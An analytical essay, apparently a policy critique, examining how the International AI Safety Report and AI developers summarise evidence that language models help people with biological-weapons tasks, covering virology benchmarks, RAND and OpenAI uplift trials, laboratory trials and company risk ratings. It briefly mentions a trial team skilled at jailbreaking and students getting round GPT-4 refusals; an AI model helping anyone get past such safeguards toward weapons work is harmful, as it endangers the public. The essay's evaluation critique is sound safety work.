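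The same 80% seems to appear again in the section's text, where Bengio writes that a recent model achieved 100% and 80% success in "simulated mass production and delivery tasks". A reader would picture a simulated operation, but the chart's legend gives the unit as the percentage of questions correct. Bengio cautions in the text that, without details of the tests, he could not say how closely they matched the practical difficulties of production or delivery. The caption lacks this important caution, so an official who copied only the chart and caption into a briefing would omit it.

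### The virology result in the later editions

The October 2025 Key Update and the 2026 edition both use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, as their main example. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer reports its own model's results, virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The technical report also states that the test measures relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

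Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that current language models can troubleshoot virology procedures better than "94% of tested subject experts". The 2026 edition names the model as o3 but describes the comparison group as "94% of domain experts". Omitting "tested" makes the claim seem to apply to virologists in general, rather than only to those who took part. The 2026 executive summary omits the figure and says instead that AI can provide "expert-level laboratory instructions".

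The 94% figure means that o3 scored higher than 94% of the experts, not that it answered 94% of the questions correctly. On the related set of 350 virology questions that OpenAI used, the average human score was 40%, so an AI could outscore most participants and still make many mistakes. The word "troubleshoot" also slightly overstates the result, because o3 answered questions about faulty experiments but did not fix any.

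In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues place the virology result under a broader claim that AI systems "match or exceed expert performance on many benchmarks" of relevant knowledge. They support this with a chart of company results, but its caption says only that the best models "approach or exceed" expert performance on a range of tests. The broader claim therefore treats results that only came close to expert level as if they had matched it.

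The chart expresses each AI score as a percentage of the expert baseline, so 100% means the AI matched the baseline, not that it got a perfect score. This makes different tests easier to compare but hides the choice of baseline. For example, Righetti read o1-preview's score on the tacit-knowledge test as about 69% from OpenAI's graph. If the questions had not changed by 2025, that score would be 110% of the strong individual expert's 63% but 86% of the expert consensus of 80%. The 2026 caption does not identify which kind of baseline each line uses.

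The qualifier "many" is fair because o3 scored below the experts on both of OpenAI's short-answer tests. However, the 2026 biology section does not discuss any test of that kind, and it gives the virology result in both the box and the body. OpenAI did not treat success on such questions as decisive. According to its *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company judged that o3 had not reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability.

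Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the text of the Key Update than in its summary. In the text, they write that AI "could soon" assist users in developing biological weapons, though the evidence is "limited and contested", and that many studies lack peer review or independent replication. In the key-information box, they write that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats". This wording presents a contested possibility as a current fact, and "uplifting" suggests measured uplift, which a knowledge test cannot show.

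Standard benchmarks also remained scarce. OpenAI used 350 virology questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then ran the Virology Capabilities Test on a final set of 322. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that do not require images. Scores published under the test's name may therefore be based on different sets of questions.

### The survey of specialised biological tools

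Besides chatbots, scientists use AI tools trained on biological data to predict or design molecules. The Report relies on surveys of these tools instead of comparisons with experts. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Webster and colleagues found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had "high misuse potential". Of these, 61.5% were fully open source, so anyone could obtain them. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools, or about 11, had any safeguards.

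The 61.5% is a share of the 23%, so tools that were both rated high and fully open made up about 14% of the highest-performing group. The Report does not give the number of tools, but 61.5% could be as few as eight out of 13. The researchers also counted accessibility towards the rating, so a tool that anyone can download was more likely to be rated high. This makes the large share of open tools somewhat less surprising.

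Both the Key Update and the 2026 edition include a chart from Webster and colleagues showing that the number of such tools is growing. A count of tools doesn't measure how powerful they are, and many of them also help researchers develop medicines. In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues infer only that some specialised knowledge and laboratory skills "may become more diffused". In the 2026 edition, they discuss chat interfaces that let non-experts operate the tools. They report little research on how much easier these interfaces make the tools to use, and call the effect on overall risk unclear. They also note that AI-generated designs often fail and need testing in a laboratory.

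### From test scores to real danger

Critics have disputed both that a high score shows an AI is dangerous and that a modest score shows it is safe. Righetti argued that a test can rule out serious help to a novice only if it is clearly easier than providing that help and the AI clearly fails it. The tests in OpenAI's system card for o1-preview did not meet that standard, because the model did well on some of them and one had no published expert score. By the same reasoning, if a multiple-choice test is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, an AI that passes it may still be a poor guide.

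In a discussion under Righetti's essay, the creator of BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory procedures, doubted whether such tests measure what people think they measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, scored 48% on ProtocolQA and GPT-4o scored 53%, but on BioLP-bench they scored 7.1% and 17%, a much larger relative gap. Righetti replied that the results were more consistent when compared with experts' scores, since o1-preview roughly matched experts on both tests. The creator of BioLP-bench answered that the two groups of experts were not comparable, because BioLP-bench had used graduate students for lack of money, while ProtocolQA had used PhD-level scientists.

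Faulty questions also make scores harder to interpret. Righetti noted that only 43% of the virology questions in one popular general benchmark were free of errors. If a biosecurity test had similar flaws, well-informed people would lose marks for correct answers, and a score of 69% might equal an expert's.

The most important objection is that written tests leave out practical obstacles. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite experts who argue that novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The Report responds partly that AI now supplies some tacit knowledge, citing the virology result. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI merely repeats textbooks, but it does not address equipment or materials, and reading a correct answer does not give a novice practised laboratory skills.

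Bengio and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that the main gap in the evidence is the difficulty of "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates", and that it is unclear whether current evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk. Evaluations may overestimate it because they leave out physical obstacles, or underestimate it because they usually test one tool at a time, while a real user could combine several. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because developers withhold some sensitive results.

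In one sentence of the 2026 edition, however, Bengio and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these tests can support. They state that "controlled studies and new benchmarks" suggest AI can provide substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone. One of the three sources they cite is the virology test, which ranked an AI against experts and did not measure uplift. They do add that larger studies are needed to confirm these findings.

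## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people with biological tasks

To learn whether AI helps people more than the internet does, researchers have to observe people using both. In a controlled trial, they randomly assign volunteers to use AI plus the internet or the internet alone, give both groups the same tasks, and measure the uplift as the difference between their scores. Assignment is random because volunteers who chose their own group might differ in other ways. For example, keen or experienced people might pick the AI, and their higher scores would look like an effect of the AI.

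Even with random assignment, one group may do better by luck. Researchers therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if AI had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A result above that threshold is called a null result, which means that luck could plausibly explain the difference, though AI may still have had an effect. The interim report's conclusion about biology in 2024 depended on two null results.

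### The studies behind the interim report

In the interim report, Bengio cites three references on whether AI provides uplift, but they come from only two projects. Reference 166 is an OpenAI study. References 411 and 429 are the final and preliminary reports of one project at RAND, an American research organisation. In the preliminary report's abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, the RAND researchers left the operational impact of AI to future research. Yet Bengio cites that report, at the end of his biology section, as work that had "assessed this uplift". The final report, which he cites earlier in the section, fits that description much better.

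*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is the final report on a trial in which 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning an attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton, Lucas and Guest then combined the biological and operational scores into one viability score, using a type of average that penalises a plan for being weak in either area.

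| Access | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average. The scores of the four teams without AI varied by six times as much, from 2.99 to 4.32, though some scenarios were harder than others. Mouton and colleagues thought the make-up of a team probably mattered much more than access to AI. They estimated that their trial could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have required a sample ten times as large.

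The results of three extra teams, all with AI, are consistent with this. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, which was skilled at jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards), came first, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success to diligent reading of academic papers. Only four specialists scored its plan, and they did so without a group discussion. The other plans' scores had fallen by more than half a point on average after such a discussion. None of the extra teams had an internet-only counterpart with similar skills, so their scores cannot measure uplift.

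Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The second statement has better support, because all 12 main teams produced poor plans, with or without AI, and the researchers acknowledged that participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. A trial with that weakness could give a null result even if AI could help someone more capable. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google, and the result reflects its safeguards as well as its capabilities.

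OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which people worked alone. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 "students" who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers without knowing who had used AI.

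On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. Part of the gain in completeness may come from language models writing long answers, whereas people searching the internet do not always record every detail they find, as OpenAI acknowledged. Some participants with access to GPT-4 never used it, so the trial measured the effect of having the model available, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

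The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The results therefore don't show that AI helps experts more than students. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so their scores may not apply to ordinary undergraduates.

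None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. It compared the groups on many measures and tasks, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 by chance. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides that threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons a p-value would have to fall below 0.005. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

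Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) reported that critics mainly objected to the correction because it redefined what counted as significant. Their objection is sound if total accuracy was the main outcome from the start, because less important comparisons should not raise the significance threshold for the main one. The correction would be appropriate if the researchers had singled out total accuracy after seeing the results. Researchers can avoid this argument by registering their main outcome before a trial begins. Walsh also thought that OpenAI's phrase "mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" might overstate the result, because the participants had only looked up information and had not made anything.

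### From two null results to "no clear current threat"

In the box at the start of the interim report's biology section, Bengio writes that AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", and that the limited studies available "do not provide clear evidence" that current systems help malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does. The statement about evidence fairly summarises two null results, but the one about threat goes further, because a busy official could easily read it as ruling out a threat.

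The International AI Safety Report is more careful in its body text, where it calls the evidence on uplift "mixed" and says that the ability of current systems to help a malicious actor "is unclear". Neither trial found a significant effect, so "mixed" is slightly misleading because it suggests that one did. The estimates pointed in opposite directions, but both trials were too small to show whether they really disagreed. Both results are compatible with a modest benefit from AI.

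The claim about obtaining pathogens also goes beyond what either team tested. Participants wrote plans in RAND's study and answers in OpenAI's, and nobody tried to acquire or grow anything. "Current systems" is also too broad, because the models in both trials were about a year old by May 2024. OpenAI used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 without tools such as web browsing. The box could have said that two small studies of 2023 models found no statistically significant improvement in written plans or answers, and that neither tested laboratory work or could reliably detect a modest benefit.

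Bengio qualifies the body text in footnote 4, on methods of measuring uplift. He notes "uncertainty about the use of statistical significance" as a measure of the risk from a model, and adds that it is hard to set the threshold at which better access to information would become dangerous. The footnote cites no source, but OpenAI had expressed both doubts in very similar words four months earlier.

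Whether to insist on statistical significance depends on which kind of error matters more. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 guards against false positives, in which researchers announce an effect that does not exist. In a safety test, a false negative may do far more harm, as OpenAI pointed out, because developers or governments might fail to act on a real danger. Small, noisy trials are also less likely to produce a significant result than large, careful ones, so treating a null result as reassurance creates an incentive to run worse trials. Ignoring chance altogether would be no better, since small trials would then raise many false alarms. Reporting the range of effects that fit the data avoids both problems.

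Even a perfect trial would leave doubt about which scores indicate danger. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, and on almost every task more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, though the differences were not statistically significant. But OpenAI could not show that 8, rather than 6, is the score at which someone becomes dangerous. A highly significant rise from 2 to 3 might leave a person no more capable of causing harm, while a rise from 7 to 8 might matter a great deal even if the result was uncertain. OpenAI also found that a quick search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips, although bioterrorism has been rare. It suspected that laboratory access and practical expertise were the more likely bottleneck.

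The footnote weakens the conclusion in the box, because if statistical significance is a doubtful measure of risk, the lack of a significant result is a poor reason to say there is no clear threat. Officials who read only the box would not know about this doubt.

### The same results in the 2025 edition

By January 2025, newer models had made the null results look out of date. In the 2025 edition, Bengio used them mainly as a May 2024 baseline for the much stronger results of OpenAI's o1. The o1 results came from comparing the model's answers with experts' answers, so they did not overturn the earlier trials. Nobody had repeated the RAND trial with o1 and found that teams with AI wrote better plans.

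Dating the null results was sensible, but May 2024 was the wrong date. The interim report came out that month, but the trials did not test GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the same month. This may matter because OpenAI later reported a far larger gain for novices using GPT-4o than the 0.25 points students gained with GPT-4, although the questions and marking differed.

The 2025 edition cites one reference, number 391, for its claim that language models help novices to plan faster than the internet alone does. The earlier trials give little support to a general claim about speed, which is a separate outcome from quality. OpenAI timed its participants and found no evidence that GPT-4 made either experts or students quicker. Members of one RAND team told Mouton and colleagues that their model "just saves time", while members of another thought theirs had "maybe slowed us down", partly because they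 had to check its answers. Newer models may well be faster to work with, but the report should have limited the claim to particular models and tasks and mentioned OpenAI's contrary result.

The 2025 edition is more explicit about the lack of evidence on laboratory work, stating that nobody had published a test of novices following an AI's instructions in the laboratory. The interim report had already noted that no study had covered practical laboratory tasks, a gap that further written tests could not fill.

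### Laboratory and computer trials in 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report suggests that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, despite weak results from earlier, small trials, and calls for larger studies to confirm this. The results of one such study came out two weeks later.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some to use mid-2025 language models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. They registered the trial's design in advance and had independent judges assess the results. They also fixed their statistical methods before learning which group was which, so they could not choose a method to suit the results, and the trial avoids the dispute about OpenAI's correction. They describe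 it as the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' performance in dual-use synthetic biology.

Few novices completed the core sequence of tasks. The rate was 5.2% among those with AI and 6.6% among those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results for individual tasks were somewhat more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

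Such a small effect was surprising given AI's high scores on written tests. Hong and colleagues point out that these tests measure neither manual skills nor whether novices can get the relevant knowledge out of an AI and apply it over weeks of work. A novice may not notice the detail of a failed experiment that a specialist might know to describe to the model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial of computer-based tasks published the same month, found a much larger effect. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who had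 used only the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three.

A ratio like this does not show what share of answers were correct. Rises from 2% to about 8% and from 20% to about 83% are both roughly fourfold, but only the second would make most answers correct. The whole interval does lie far above 1, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the uplift. The two trials are compatible, because answering a hard question at a computer requires much less than making an experiment work.

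Zhang and colleagues also found that the language models often did better alone than novices did when using them. The novices therefore didn't get all the help the models could give, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected good answers. Testing a model alone will overstate how much it helps such users. However, uplift could rise without better models if people became better at using them, so a null result in one group of novices may not hold for the next.

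No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published, so the results from Hong and colleagues are still the best evidence about practical work. However, they apply to systems more than a year old.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The completion rates in the laboratory trial show how little a null result can establish. With 153 participants, the rates of 5.2% and 6.6% correspond to four successes among 77 people with AI and five among 76 without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The data are therefore consistent with AI preventing nearly four-fifths of successes or nearly tripling them.

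If AI really doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about one time in four. The other three times, the researchers would correctly report "no significant difference". To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as it had.

The estimate for individual tasks is more informative, because many more people succeeded at a single task than at the whole sequence. Its interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1 (no effect), so this result is not significant either. The interval ranges from a reduction in success of about a quarter, perhaps because AI distracted or misled people, to more than a doubling. It excludes 4, so a fourfold uplift like the one on computer-based tasks looks unlikely in the laboratory, at least with these models and novices. Reporting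 only that the difference was not significant would omit this reassuring evidence.

How much a 1.4-fold uplift matters depends on the starting success rate. It would raise a 50% rate to 70%, but a 5% rate only to 7%.

The same reasoning applies to the RAND trial. The figures published by Mouton and colleagues imply a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which is still a bad plan on their scale. The trial therefore gave reasonable grounds for doubting that the models of 2023 could turn such teams into competent attackers, but not for saying that the models did not help at all.

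These data might support this summary: "Novices using mid-2025 AI models may have done somewhat better on individual laboratory tasks than novices using only the internet (best estimate 1.4 times the success rate, plausible range 0.7 to 2.6), but very few in either group completed the full sequence." An official could shorten this to "no proven benefit in the laboratory", but not to "no benefit". The large gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks needs a separate sentence, because a single statement about "biological tasks" would hide the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

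## Company risk ratings and the phrase "could not rule out"

When tests and trials are inconclusive, a company still has to decide whether to release its model and with which safeguards. Large AI developers express these decisions as risk ratings, which are their judgements of whether a model has reached a danger threshold. The company sets the threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests, and interprets the results. The 2025 and 2026 editions both cite these judgements as part of the evidence on biological misuse.

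### How a company rates its own model

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the rating procedure the company used at the time of the 2025 edition. OpenAI rated each model in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and recommended the ratings. The highest of the four became the model's overall rating. GPT-4o was borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, so its overall rating was medium. If a model crossed the high threshold, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium.

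A company's risk rating is more a judgement than a measurement. The company applies written criteria, which it sets itself, to mixed evidence about its own models, and others could reasonably reach a different rating.

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework as "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that business interests could influence the classifications. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that even the revised framework does not oblige OpenAI to evaluate any risk, and lets the chief executive decide whether to run evaluations, who runs them and with what resources. This second criticism concerns what the policy permits and does not show that OpenAI skipped tests. The company has published long accounts of the tests it ran.

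### From "low" to "medium" in the 2025 edition

In the body of the 2025 edition, Bengio writes that OpenAI concluded its o1 models could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI therefore raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". The executive summary and the key findings repeat the change but identify OpenAI only as "one AI company" and "one major AI company", so anyone who reads only those sections cannot look up what the company meant by "medium".

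OpenAI rated GPT-4o, its best model in May 2024, as low risk and the more capable o1 as medium risk, so the rise reflected a new model rather than a reassessment of an old one. The medium rating concerned help for experts, not novices. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI would release a model, so the change did not in itself oblige the company to hold anything back. Readers of the summaries could easily mistake "medium" for a moderate chance of an attack, which would also depend on how many people want to carry one out and what else they need.

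OpenAI rated the same model "low-risk" for cybersecurity, although it scored better than GPT-4o on hacking tests. The International AI Safety Report mentions this in the body of the cyber section, but not in the section's opening box, the executive summary or the key findings. The key findings state that new evidence on "AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks" led a company to raise its biological rating, so a reader could reasonably assume that the cyber rating had risen too. Both ratings came from the same company's tests of the same model, so if the biological rating was good enough evidence for the key findings, the cyber rating was too, even though an unchanged rating is less newsworthy.

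### How three decisions became one sentence

In the October 2025 Key Update, Bengio describes three companies' decisions to release models with stronger safeguards, each in different words. The press release, in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, combines them into one statement that "multiple major AI developers" had acted after being unable to "definitively rule out" that their models could help with weapons.

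The second Key Update, in November, reported that three leading developers' internal testing "could not rule out" misuse of their models to help create biological weapons. The body of the 2026 edition replaces the number with "several major AI developers" and specifies that the help would go to novices. The key developments refer to "multiple AI companies" and to models that could "meaningfully" help novices, and the press release carried by AAP uses almost the same words. "Three" would have been more informative than "multiple". The opening box of the 2026 biology section usefully limits the statement to "(some) recent models".

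The companies' own accounts are in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). OpenAI repeated its wording almost exactly in the system card for its next major model, GPT-5.

| Company and model | Threshold | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, in obtaining, making or using CBRN weapons | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
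| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | Meaningful help for a novice in creating severe biological harm | No "definitive evidence" that the model could do this |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Significant help for a "low-resourced actor", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Early alert threshold reached, and "further study" needed on the threshold itself |

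None of the companies concluded that its model had crossed the main threshold, which is the most important fact omitted from the 2026 sentence. Only Anthropic used the words "rule out" in its conclusion, but it was referring to whether the model needed ASL-3, its package of stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic later wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model could help people with basic science backgrounds, which is much closer to the Report's version.

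OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of danger, which is logically different from being unable to rule danger out. Both are true when the danger is uncertain, and OpenAI evidently considered it uncertain here. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI said "we can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, and added that releasing it without safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. The Report's paraphrase is therefore fair, but it changes the emphasis from the missing proof of danger to the missing proof of safety.

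Google DeepMind's "critical capability level" marks the point at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* also includes an alert threshold, which warns that a model may be approaching that level. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, but the company had not yet decided whether it had reached the critical level. "Could not rule out" correctly describes that open question but omits the finding that the model had reached the alert threshold. "Novices" is also a poor substitute for "low-resourced actor", which could include a trained biologist with little money or equipment.

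The 2026 wording also simplifies the order of events. Soon after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready early and to gain practice in running them. Its tests of Opus 4 then failed to show that the protections were unnecessary. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard unless the company has determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Under that rule, failing to rule out danger has the same practical effect as finding it.

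### What the tests could have shown

The system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how Anthropic reached a decision from mixed results. For several tests, the company published the score that would have reassured it, the score that would have worried it, or both.

| Test | Reassuring score | Worrying score | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Uplift of 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
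| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | – | At least expert level on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | – | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the expert average |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%.

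The resulting uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's own threshold, but the company judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible with so few participants. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86, which is above the threshold. However, readers could not tell from the phrase "could not rule out" that every participant made critical failures.

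The upper line may have been impossible to reach. If the highest possible score was 100%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%. Anthropic gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, reaching it would have required an impossible score of 105%. With this control group, the trial could reassure Anthropic or leave it undecided, but it could not have produced a result in the range that the company considered a significant additional risk.

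Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, so "could not rule out" was more than a standard disclaimer. Yet Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two long virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. The company based its decision on the evidence as a whole, including an uplift of only 1.70 times in the planning trial.

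OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices, but the biological tests it listed for ChatGPT Agent included no trial with novices. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that lacked the usual refusals, and estimated how much it would help people with different levels of experience. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that the model's errors could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

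The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, listed only Anthropic as having run a human uplift trial. The comparison presumably covered only recent models, since OpenAI had run a trial of GPT-4 in early 2024. Without such a trial, a model's high scores on written tests don't show whether it would help novices.

### What the phrase implies about probability

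Like the Chair's note on o3, the phrase "testing could not rule out X" gives no probability for X. A reader's concern should depend on how likely X was before testing and how often the test rules out X when a model is harmless.

Suppose a company develops 100 models, five of which could give novices serious help, and its test never clears any of those five. A good test might clear 76 of the 95 harmless models. That leaves 24 models for which the company cannot rule out serious help, and about one in five of them is dangerous. A poorer test might clear only ten of the harmless models, leaving 90, of which about one in 18 is dangerous. With either test, the company could truthfully say of any uncleared model that it "could not rule out" serious help, although the model is nearly four times as likely to be dangerous if the better test was used.

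As AI improves, multiple-choice tests can rule out danger for fewer harmless models. Google DeepMind describes the knowledge these tests cover as "necessary, but not sufficient" for a malicious person to succeed, so a model that passes may still be harmless. Once most new models pass, a company that relies on these tests can rule out danger for almost none of them. Anthropic had already reached this point with the virology questions in the table, on which even its previous model beat the experts' average.

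The companies also use different baselines. Anthropic measures help against the tools available in 2023, and Google DeepMind measures it against using no generative AI. Neither comparison shows how much a new model adds to what a person could already get from a rival's product, so three companies reporting the same concern may be describing the same help.

### Whether governments should hear about it

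There is a good case for including these decisions in the Report. Stronger safeguards cost money and inconvenience customers, so adopting them is some evidence that a company takes the danger seriously. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, along with filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, lists OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence among practices other developers could copy. Governments facing the evidence dilemma also need to know when companies can no longer show that their models are safe.

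People easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) leaves the uncertainty out of its headline, although the article's first sentence says "might". Fortune reported that OpenAI had classed its model as "high risk", but OpenAI's term was "High capability". The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* says the model has "crossed a critical threshold", which Google DeepMind had not concluded. An official who has only the Report's single sentence is more likely to make the same mistake than these journalists, who had the companies' documents.

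The companies' interests are harder to assess. Safeguards are expensive, so a company has a reason to give its model a low risk rating, but a precautionary higher rating can let it release the model sooner. Anthropic wrote that evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, and that it was still assessing Opus 4 when it released the model. Adopting the safeguards let it start selling the model before finishing that assessment. This does not make the decision insincere, but the cost of the safeguards has to be weighed against the cost of delaying the release.

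The International AI Safety Report and company documents also cite each other. Anthropic quotes the 2025 edition's statement that AI is "lowering some barriers" to chemical and biological weapons to explain why it restricts help with weapons. The October 2025 Key Update then cites company documents for its description of safeguards. Anthropic based its decision on its own tests, so the reasoning is not circular, but an official who reads both documents should not count them as independent confirmation.

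On balance, governments should hear about these decisions, but they should also be told that none of the three developers concluded its model had crossed its main threshold. A sentence slightly longer than the 2026 version could say both and be much harder to misread: "In 2025, three developers added safeguards as a precaution because their tests did not settle whether new models could seriously help people develop biological weapons; none concluded that its model had crossed its main threshold."

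### Ratings after the 2026 edition

OpenAI's most serious ratings in 2026 concerned hacking. On 5 February, two days after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), in which it first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the next level up, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra its first model rated Critical for cybersecurity.

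Astra went from an open question to a formal rating in less than four weeks. One example does not show how often this happens, and the opposite could happen too. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. Still, Astra's case is a good reason to include a date and a model name in any statement that a company "could not rule out" a danger.

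Anthropic has changed its thresholds. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A minister could give very different impressions of the risk depending on which statement they quoted. The uplift finding concerns well-resourced groups, so it does not answer the 2026 edition's question about novices.

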